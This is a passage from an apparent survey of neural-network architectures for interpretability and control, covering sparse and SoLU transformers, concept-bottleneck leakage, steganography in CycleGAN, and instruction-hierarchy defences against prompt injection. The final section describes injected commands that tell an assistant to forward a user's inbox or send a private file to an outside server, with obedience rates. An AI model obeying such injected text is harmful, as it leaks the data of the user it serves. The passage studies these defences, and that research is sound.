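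The last two rows matter most for a model with public weights. Jin and colleagues emphasise the first of the two, in which the developer fine-tunes the model with the new experts attached and deletes them just before release. Hazardous knowledge then returned much less than with other methods of forgetting. With the strongest of those other methods, Qwen3.5's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3% after the same fine-tuning. But someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the deleted experts, so the last row is probably a better guide to what further training could do. In that row, the score roughly doubled in two of the three models, even though the researchers removed life-science material from the fine-tuning data.

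## Architectures meant to make networks readable

Designers use experts mainly to save computation, but researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have changed the transformer to make the trained network easier to understand. Anthropic changed the function that neurons apply, and the trained networks partly bypassed the change. OpenAI forced almost all of a network's weights to zero. So far the trained networks have not bypassed this restriction, but they have been small and have required far more computation.

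### Softmax linear units

In an ordinary MLP layer, each neuron's output depends only on its own input, so training can easily spread a concept over many neurons, as it does in superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with one that makes neurons compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \, \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction is neuron $i$'s share of a fixed total, so a strong neuron leaves little for the others. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). The strong neurons go from 4 times as active as the weak ones to about 80 times.

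SoLU also shrinks features that are spread over several neurons more than features that have a neuron to themselves. For example, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both have length 2. SoLU turns the first into (1.42, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 71% of the length, and the second into (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), which keeps only 31%. Training should therefore tend to give important features their own neurons.

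To test this, three of the researchers rated neurons from ordinary and SoLU models without knowing which was which. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading roughly 20 passages that activated it strongly. They called the neuron interpretable if one rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. The difference was smaller at the largest size, 64 layers and 50 billion weights, where the share was 33% in the ordinary model and 42% in the SoLU model. The raters saw 60 neurons from each model, so the individual percentages are rough.

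### How normalisation restores a suppressed signal

Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalisation step immediately after SoLU, and the models performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size they tried. They used this version in the ratings.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. (It usually also applies a learned scale, which we ignore here.) The suppressed vector (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) has an average of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so normalising it gives back the original vector, (1, −1, 1, −1). The concentrated vector becomes (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). Both have length 2 again, so normalisation has undone the suppression of the spread feature.

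The formula shows the same thing. Multiplying a whole vector by a positive number doesn't change its normalised value, so the sum at the bottom of SoLU cancels:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\, e^{x})$$

The exponential still enlarges strong neurons relative to weak ones, so the design keeps some of its intended effect. But dividing by the sum changes only the numbers researchers inspect, because they read the neurons before the normalisation. The rest of the network receives the same values with or without the division.

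Elhage and colleagues suspect that some features in the trained models have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are active. Other features are spread over many neurons and matter mainly when none of the first kind is active, because the normalisation then enlarges them. In an informal check that was not blinded, one of the researchers looked at about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the normalisation than before it.

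The drop in performance and its recovery are also indirect evidence that ordinary transformers use superposition. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the extra normalisation might help training in other ways. The normalisation may also explain part of the improvement in the ratings, since a 16-layer model with it but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU one.

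After publication, the researchers became more pessimistic about the rating. A neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active, and a design that encourages strong activations to be clear can improve the score without removing the other meanings. Someone who looked only at the readable neurons could wrongly conclude that they understood the whole layer. Still, SoLU helped the researchers understand many neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress.

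### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code while restricting the connections between parts of the network. After each training update, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls gradually during the first half of training, until about one weight in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can return, because the program still updates it and keeps it if it is then among the largest.

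When most of a transformer's weights must be zero, spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections. The coordinates of the residual stream also matter, because rotating the stream, which is harmless in an ordinary transformer, would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, a pruning program learned which nodes to keep and froze the others at their average values. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads or writes one coordinate of the stream. The program searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, at which the right answer typically gets a probability of about 86%. Measured by their number of connections, the circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally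 well. Freezing the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance, so those nodes were necessary.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quote, and a second neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

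Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. If each open bracket contributes 1, two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 200 tokens give 0.01. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a nested list with a single bracket if the list was long. This happened even in the complete model, not pruned down to the circuit, and in dense models of similar ability. The result supports the explanation more strongly than the circuit's small size does, because nobody had used this error to find the circuit.

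Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but not numbers scattered among zeros. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero also makes the model worse at predicting text. Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but the researchers don't expect them ever to match dense ones.

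### When the pruning finds the wrong circuit

The 16-fold figure depends on the pruning program, which can produce a convincing but false explanation. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. He then used the program to find a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This task is nonsense, so nothing in training should have taught it to the model. The program still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

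In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The pruning examples always included one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the complete model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave that pronoun a probability near zero, so those circuits cannot describe how the complete model works.

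Rescaling seems to be part of the problem here too. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the final layer normalisation multiplies what remains by a larger factor. A few nodes that made small contributions in the complete model can then determine the output. When Drori fixed the normalisation scale at its values from the complete model, the circuits became much larger. This improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another, so it isn't a full solution. He had also set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which generally produced smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful.

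Drori blames the pruning method and doesn't conclude that sparse training has failed. The search for an explanation exploited the normalisation, but the weights that training set to zero are still zero. Researchers would still need to repeat the size comparison with a more faithful method before relying on the 16-fold figure.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights instead of circuits. They delete a weight, find the passages where the model's predictions change most, and use a language model to write a rule describing those passages. A rule is good if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text and work on passages that weren't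 used to write it.

In the OpenAI model, 15.0% of the surviving MLP weights had a rule that reliably passed. The figure was 9.6% in another sparse model, 1.5% in a dense model of the same design, and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. By this test, sparse training makes individual weights much easier to explain, but most of the surviving weights still have no short explanation that passes.

### What the zeros guarantee

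In a finished sparse network, a neuron with zero weight on a coordinate receives no direct input from that coordinate, whatever the prompt. These zeros come from the training program, which strictly limits how many nonzero weights each matrix may keep. The transformer's computation graph does not require them, so further training without the limit can make those weights nonzero again.

The constraint limits the number of connections, and the designers expect readability to follow. Training still determines which connections survive. A node's signal can carry information in its strength, so knowing when the node is active doesn't fully explain it. In the bracket circuit, for example, one node has different levels outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues also found that circuits for harder tasks often spread a concept over several nodes that also do other work.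 A neuron without a direct connection to some information may still receive it through a neuron in an earlier layer.

The researchers deliberately left one part dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. With their vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Because of it, the sparse weights don't have to memorise which tokens often follow each other, and its meaning is simple enough that it doesn't obviously hide anything.

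### Larger models and links to dense ones

Making a sparse model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, suggests that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the 124 million weights in GPT-2 small. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in 2026.

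A small sparse model might still help explain a dense one. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" between their layers that learned to translate one model's internal vectors into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quote to resemble its signal for a single quote, and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

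*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a network that enforces the sparse activity SoLU only encouraged. For each token, the network keeps the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and sets the rest to zero. In an automated test of how well a short description predicts a neuron's activity, where guessing scores 50%, these neurons scored 87% and those of a dense model with the same loss scored 61%. The test favoured strong activations, so it has some of the same weakness as the SoLU ratings. In a dense layer trained to imitate a sparse one, each neuron combined about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons.

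The network has only five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Within the range of sizes tested, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. This result is encouraging but may not hold for a model that has to learn much more.

New architectures may also be less necessary than these comparisons suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features that sparse autoencoders find.

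### Modules from sparsity and noise

Restrictions on connections or activity can also affect how a network divides its work. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks to calculate five functions of two numbers, such as $a+b$ and $a^2$. The networks had three hidden layers of 300 neurons, with no built-in modules. The researchers added a penalty on the absolute size of each weight. Reducing a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers this penalty by 0.1 but would lower a penalty on its square by only 0.01, so the absolute penalty is much better at eliminating small weights.

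After training, the researchers kept only the weights most important to one function. When the penalty was strong enough, this small group computed that function almost as well as the whole network but did worse on the others. The division was clearest in the deepest hidden layer, which scored 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong one on a measure that rises as each weight's influence becomes concentrated on fewer functions. The first layer remained largely shared. The squared penalty produced larger, less specialised groups. A tiny two-layer transformer also formed specialised groups under the absolute penalty.

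Noise can have a similar effect. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to calculate a separate function of each of four unrelated inputs. They added random noise to every neuron during training. The network mixed the four calculations when the noise had a constant size, but formed four separate groups of neurons when the noise grew with each neuron's activity.

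For a network with one hidden layer, noise raises the average squared error by

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,k} W_{ki}^2 \, |h_i|^{\alpha}$$

where $h_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $W_{ki}$ is its weight to output $k$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Take a neuron with an activity of 3 and a single outgoing weight of 2. With constant noise, $\alpha$ is 0 and the neuron costs $4\sigma^2$ however active it is. With $\alpha = 2$ it costs $36\sigma^2$. Constant noise therefore acts like a penalty on squared weights, and mixing the calculations doesn't increase this penalty. Noise that depends on activity penalises strong activity on heavily used connections. It wasn't sufficient by itself, however, since a network without nonlinear neurons stayed mixed. Stronger noise also made the modules clearer at the expense of accuracy.

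These networks were tiny, and their tasks were easy to separate because each function had its own outputs, whereas a language model uses the same vocabulary for every subject. Language models are also commonly trained with weight decay, which resembles the squared penalty that had little effect in either study. So the experiments probably don't explain why Han and colleagues found groups of neurons for language and reasoning in large language models.

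### Why the zeros have held

SoLU shrank spread-out features, but the next step in the network could enlarge them again. The sparse models instead set some connection weights to exactly zero, and rescaling can't enlarge those. The sparse models also use a normalisation that doesn't subtract the average, so a coordinate at zero stays at zero.

The designs also differ in how much performance their designers have recovered. Anthropic restored SoLU models to ordinary performance by adding a component, but the suppressed features returned through it. OpenAI's sparse models are still far less efficient than dense ones, and a developer might add dense parts to close the gap. One of the sparse models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested already has a dense output step, which recovers some of the lost performance. Before relying on such a model's readable circuits, researchers would need to check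 whether its dense parts carry the overlapping features that the sparse weights were meant to prevent.

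## Concept bottleneck models and information leakage

A concept bottleneck model is a network that can compute its answer only from a restricted set of named values. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that identifies birds. The first half of the network turns a photograph into scores for 112 attributes, such as black wing colour, and the second half predicts the species from those scores alone. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a birdwatcher can correct the score, and the second half then predicts the species again.

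The architecture prevents the second half of the model from receiving the photograph. Designers also expect each score to carry only the attribute it is named for, but the architecture doesn't enforce this, and researchers have repeatedly found that scores carry other information too.

### Three ways to train the two halves

Koh and colleagues start with an ordinary image network, resize one layer so that it has one number per concept, and train those numbers to match labels that people have given to the images. They compare three training methods:

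- In independent training, the first half learns to predict the concepts from the image, and the second half learns to predict the species from the true concepts. The halves meet only after training.
- In sequential training, the first half learns in the same way, but the second half then learns from the first half's predictions.
- In joint training, both halves learn at once.

Joint training minimises

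$$L = L_{\text{label}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}}\big(g(x),\, c\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $g$ and $f$ are the two halves, $c$ is the true concepts and $y$ is the true species. The number $\lambda$ determines how much wrong concepts cost compared with a wrong species. Only joint training changes the first half in response to errors about the species. If $\lambda$ is small, it can distort the concept scores whenever that helps the second half.

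The independent and sequential models misidentified the bird species in about 24% of images, the joint model in 19.9%, and an ordinary network in 17.5%. Koh and colleagues also graded knee arthritis from x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. All three bottleneck models did about as well as an ordinary network on this task, with typical errors of 0.42–0.44 on a scale from 0 to 3. Supplying the true values of two concepts reduced the error to about 0.3. However, a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ did slightly worse when it received the true concepts, so its concept scores evidently didn't represent what their names suggested.

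### How a score can carry more than its name

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these concepts can't tell them apart. But the first half of the network could learn to give cats 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and dogs 0.90 and 0.95. All four scores mean "yes", so the concept loss hardly rises, and the second half can identify the animal by checking which score is larger. Researchers call this information leakage. The network gets around a constraint, as SoLU models do when normalisation restores suppressed features.

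Storing concepts as numerical scores leaves room for leakage because the scores can carry far more information than yes/no values. Three yes/no concepts have $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations, so they carry at most 3 bits. If a computer stores each concept as a 16-bit number, each can take up to $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ values, and the three together can carry up to 48 bits. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. Three yes/no concepts can therefore distinguish at most eight species, while a single 16-bit score could in principle distinguish all 200.

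A trained network may not use all this capacity. But a bottleneck limits only how much information gets through, not what that information means. (The same is true when the bottleneck is the text a language model writes.) Restricting the values to yes or no doesn't guarantee their meaning either, because 112 yes/no values can still carry up to 112 bits.

### Experiments with missing and irrelevant concepts

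In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained x-ray models with only one concept each and compared each model with a predictor given the true value of that concept. The predictor's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while the jointly trained model's was between 0.44 and 0.50. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a single concept score did nearly as well as ten. The errors of the independent and sequential models were much closer to those of the predictor given the true concept.

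Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even without joint training, when the first half is trained with no knowledge of the final task. They took a set of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a first half on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The right answer to both was always no. They then kept the first half unchanged and trained a second half to tell from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The model reached 69% accuracy, although the true concepts would have allowed only 50%, since half the digits were odd.

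A score of this kind depends on how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no. A 9, for example, may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher score for "is a 4". The scores therefore preserve some differences between the digits, although nobody trained the first half to preserve them.

Even meaningless concepts can leak information. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of 0, 1, 6 and 7 in random ways and used the side each image fell on as a "concept". With 100 of these concepts, the second half of a model told odd digits from even ones 92.4% of the time from the scores and 78.3% from the yes/no values, so yes/no values can also carry unintended information.

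Mahinpei and colleagues then tested what joint training does when a concept is missing. Each example had three unrelated numbers, and the task was to decide whether at least two were positive. The model had concepts only for the signs of the first two. When those signs agree, which happens half the time, they determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third number, so knowing only the first two signs allows at most 75% accuracy. A network given the true signs reached 75%, but the jointly trained model reached over 90% using its two concept scores. Each score also carried information about the missing sign. Given one example where the third number was positive and one where it was negative, either score ranked the two correctly about 75% of the time.

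Giving the model a third, unnamed score didn't fix this. The researchers hoped this score would represent the missing concept, but it didn't do so consistently across training runs.

### Where the concept predictors look

A concept score can also be correct without depending on the part of the image that shows the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score, to see which parts of a photograph determined the score for each bird concept. The wing pattern score depended on the whole bird, and the leg colour score didn't depend on the leg. This happened in both independent and joint models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that the bird's eye was often important for other concepts, and that models made predictions about body parts that weren't visible in the photograph.

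The training labels probably encourage this. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, so a network that recognises a crow by its outline can get "wing colour: black" right without using the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models, which makes the saliency maps weaker evidence than the experiments with missing concepts.

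### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores $\hat c$ add about the label $y$ once we know the yes/no concepts $c$:

$$I_{\text{leakage}} = I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty. In the test with three numbers, knowing the two signs leaves no uncertainty half the time and 1 bit otherwise, for an average of 0.5 bits. If the scores also revealed the third sign perfectly, no uncertainty would remain, so the leakage would be 0.5 bits.

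Researchers can't calculate this exactly for a real network, so they estimate it by training another model to predict from the scores. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested a measure of this kind mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the conditions. It detected the expected trends, but its stability depended on the type of classifier they used for the estimate.

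*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two published measures to four designs. The first measures how much more information a predicted concept contains about the label than the true concept does. The second measures how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than the true concepts do. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 on the first measure, while two designs that represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number scored 0.098 and 0.108. Each figure comes from one training run.

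The fourth design had a leakage score of only 0.002. It predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts have nothing to leak. A low leakage score is therefore not evidence that a model's answer depends on its concepts.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to round the scores, so that the second half receives only yes or no. Havasi and colleagues compared this with other designs on the bird photographs:

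| Design | Species correct (%) | All concepts correct at once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, joint training, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 82.1 | 0.1 |
| Scores, joint training, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 82.7 | 47.9 |
| Scores, independent training | 72.8 | 48.1 |
| Yes/no values | 79.5 | 68.0 |
| Yes/no values, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.7 | 81.4 |

The model in the first row identified the right species in 82.1% of the photographs but almost never got every concept right. Accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower with yes/no values than with the best joint model, though the comparison isn't exact because the second half of the yes/no models had an extra layer. Corrections also worked better with yes/no values. The joint and sequential models quickly got worse as the researchers supplied true concepts, because each correction erased leaked information that the second half relied on.

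The last design recovers most of the lost accuracy. It predicts each concept from the image and the concepts it has already predicted, so it can learn that fur and scales don't occur together. It took roughly five times as long to train as the models with scores.

Predicting the concepts in sequence can't supply a concept missing from the list, so Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed yes/no values that training can use to encode whatever the named concepts leave out. With the side channel, models trained on only some of the bird concepts matched the accuracy of joint models. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel might make corrections less reliable, since the unnamed values could also encode the concept a person is trying to correct. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked, but less well when the model had only one or two groups of named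 concepts.

With the side channel, the named concepts no longer fully explain the answer. An operator can switch it off to get a prediction from the named concepts alone, but loses the extra accuracy. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) says that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to correct concepts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) keeps continuous scores but changes the training objective. Ordinary training requires that the concept can be predicted from the score, and a score that encoded the entire image would satisfy this. The paper's method also requires that the score can be predicted from the concept. For a yes/no concept, it penalises scores that differ from 3 when the concept is present and from −3 when it is absent, and it adds random noise,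 which makes small differences harder to use. This discourages leakage but doesn't rule it out. If it removed all leakage, the second half of the network would receive information only about the named concepts, so a missing concept would limit its accuracy just as it does with yes/no values.

### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that preventing leakage loses too much accuracy, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent model identified 47.6% of species. A model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%, and predicted the concepts almost as well.

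The second model's training included a penalty for naming the wrong species when all 22 concepts had their true values. This pushed the second half toward using the named concepts, and corrections improved its answers. To check how it used them, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched the independent model's, compared with 4.5 between two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

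This is good evidence that a model can leak and still respond sensibly to corrections, which may be all a radiologist needs. It is less useful to someone who wants to be sure the model ignored everything outside the list, such as the background of a photograph. The unnamed values presumably produced most of the gain of 26 percentage points, and nobody knows what they represent. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model rely on misleading cues, but leaves this concern aside because it applies to neural networks in general.

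Koh and colleagues' results show why a strict bottleneck could be worth using here despite its drawbacks. They gave each species its own type of background during training and changed the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network's species error rate was 62.7%, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models. The concepts reduced the background's influence, though the models still made far more errors than on the original photographs.

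### A photograph hidden in a map

Leakage can also occur when the intermediate result is a picture that looks normal to a person. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied a system that translates between aerial photographs and maps, using about 1,000 of each. One network turns a photograph into a map, and another turns the map back into a photograph. Training rewards maps that look real, but it also rewards the second network for recovering the original photograph, including details that a real map would leave out. The first network learned to meet both goals by hiding those details in the map as a fine-grained, nearly invisible pattern.

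*Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) tries to prevent this in a similar system that generates microscope images of cell nuclei, by filtering out the finest patterns in each image. Because the filter selects patterns only by how fine they are, it removes some real detail inside the nuclei along with the hidden signal.

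## Role labels that separate instructions from data

A concept bottleneck model can use a score labelled "wing colour" to carry other information, and the role labels in a chat model's input have a similar weakness. A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, and the software around it inserts special tokens to mark where each message begins and its role. The system role is for the developer's instructions, the user role for a person's requests, the assistant role for the model's replies, and the tool role for material the model has fetched, such as web pages and emails. Some models also have a role for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

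Developers treat these labels as marking levels of authority. The system message takes priority over the user's message, and the model may use information in tool text but shouldn't follow instructions there. But the network processes the markers as just more tokens. The lookup table gives the word "forward" the same vector in a user's request and in a stranger's email, and attention heads at later positions can attend to both. The network must infer a word's role from the surrounding text, and training determines how well it does this.

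Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in text that the model should treat as data. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message. The message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant follows it.

### Training a model to respect the labels

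Wallace and colleagues, at OpenAI, ranked the roles and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the ranking. For training examples with compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" across messages of different rank and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In other examples, a lower-ranked message conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked message, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

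On all the main tests, the trained model resisted attacks better than a similar model trained without these examples, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of its training, such as injections through tools other than a web browser. Its general ability was about the same, but it refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Later work has extended the approach. For example, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five ranks.

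This training changes the weights but not the computation graph. Any head that could attend to tool text before the training still can, so the model is expected to use the labels to follow the ranking, but the architecture doesn't force it to.

Good test results also don't show why a model resists injected commands. It may ignore them because they came from a tool, which should protect it against unfamiliar attacks too. Or it may ignore them because they resemble attacks in its training data, in which case a new kind of attack could succeed.

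### Measuring who the model takes to be speaking

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses role probes to tell these explanations apart. These are simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from the model's internal vectors. In real conversations, the label and the writing style go together, so a probe trained on them could learn the style instead of the label. The researchers therefore took neutral passages from the web and put each one inside the markers for five roles in turn. The words were the same in every version, so the probes could learn only what the markers changed.

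They then tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probes gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. The average for the reasoning was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text. In the latter case, the probes gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text.

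The result held for other roles and models. The researchers took user messages from 200 real conversations and labelled them as tool output in four models. On average, the probes still gave the messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool text. The probes were also less likely to classify a token as system text the later it came in a system message, and inserting more system markers did not change this. This may be why long system messages lose priority.

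The probe readings, available before a model wrote its first token, also predicted when it would fail. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probes gave the command the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% of the time when they gave it the highest.

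They found a similar pattern for outside text that resembled the model's own reasoning. Harmful compliance rose from 9% to 90% as the probes became more confident that the text was reasoning. Rewording the text to remove the resemblance, while keeping its argument, reduced compliance from 61% to 10%, so the style seems to cause the failures.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the role boundary "does not exist in latent space" (the model's internal vectors). This claim goes further than their evidence. A probe tracks the directions in which role markers shift the vectors for neutral text. Style may shift the vectors further in those directions while the true label remains available in others. The study also covers only models with 20 to 120 billion weights.

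Role probes may eventually help detect attacks, but they aren't yet reliable enough to use alone. In an exploratory test on Qwen and Gemma models, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Marking every token

Markers appear only at the edges of a message, so a word in the middle of a long document may be thousands of tokens from the nearest one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, instead label every token. Their model has one learned vector for each of four roles and adds the appropriate one to each token's usual vector:

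$$x_m = e_{\text{token}(m)} + s_{\text{role}(m)}$$

Here $m$ is the token's position. In a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model trained without examples of attacks, this raised the average share of injections resisted to 66.4%, from 50.6% with special markers. When training included attacks, the share resisted rose from 82.9% to 90.3% for attacks placed differently from those in training. But Wu and colleagues say the method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

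Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees. They take the coordinates in pairs, swap the two numbers in each pair and reverse one sign:

$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$$

The initial vector for each word in the data is then at a right angle to the vector for the same word in an instruction. The rotation adds no weights. The application decides which text counts as data, so the sender of an email can't prevent the rotation by changing what the email says.

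The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion weights on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They then inserted an unrelated instruction into each prompt, once in the instructions and once in the data. A model gets a high separation score if it follows the inserted instruction when it appears in the instructions but not when it appears in the data. The ordinary models in this comparison also had special markers and a prompt explaining which part was data.

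| Separation score (%) | Ordinary model | Segment embeddings | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 |

Rotation improved the score in all six models, while segment embeddings gave no consistent gain. Mistral 7B improved the most, by 44.1 points, but it also became worse at carrying out legitimate instructions on the same test, falling from 45.0% to 25.3%. The other models lost little or no general ability.

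Rotation also made injections less successful without stopping them. On average, the success rate of injections hidden in ordinary text fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on a harder set from 45.6% to 28.1%. Rotation made no difference on one test of attacks by users themselves. To check that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues removed it from the injected words only. The model then carried out the injected instruction almost twice as often.

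### Why later layers can still mix instructions and data

The rotation happens once, before the first layer, and the weights determine what happens next. Suppose a word's vector is (3, 1) in an instruction and is rotated to (−1, 3) in data. A neuron with weights (3, 1) gets 10 from the instruction and 0 from the data, so its output distinguishes the two. The same design also permits a neuron with weights (2, 4), which gets 10 from both.

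Attention mixes instructions and data more directly. To summarise an email, the model has to copy information from the email to the position where it writes the answer, and the same residual stream there also carries the user's request. A hard constraint that blocked every path from the data to the answer would prevent injections, but the model couldn't use the email.

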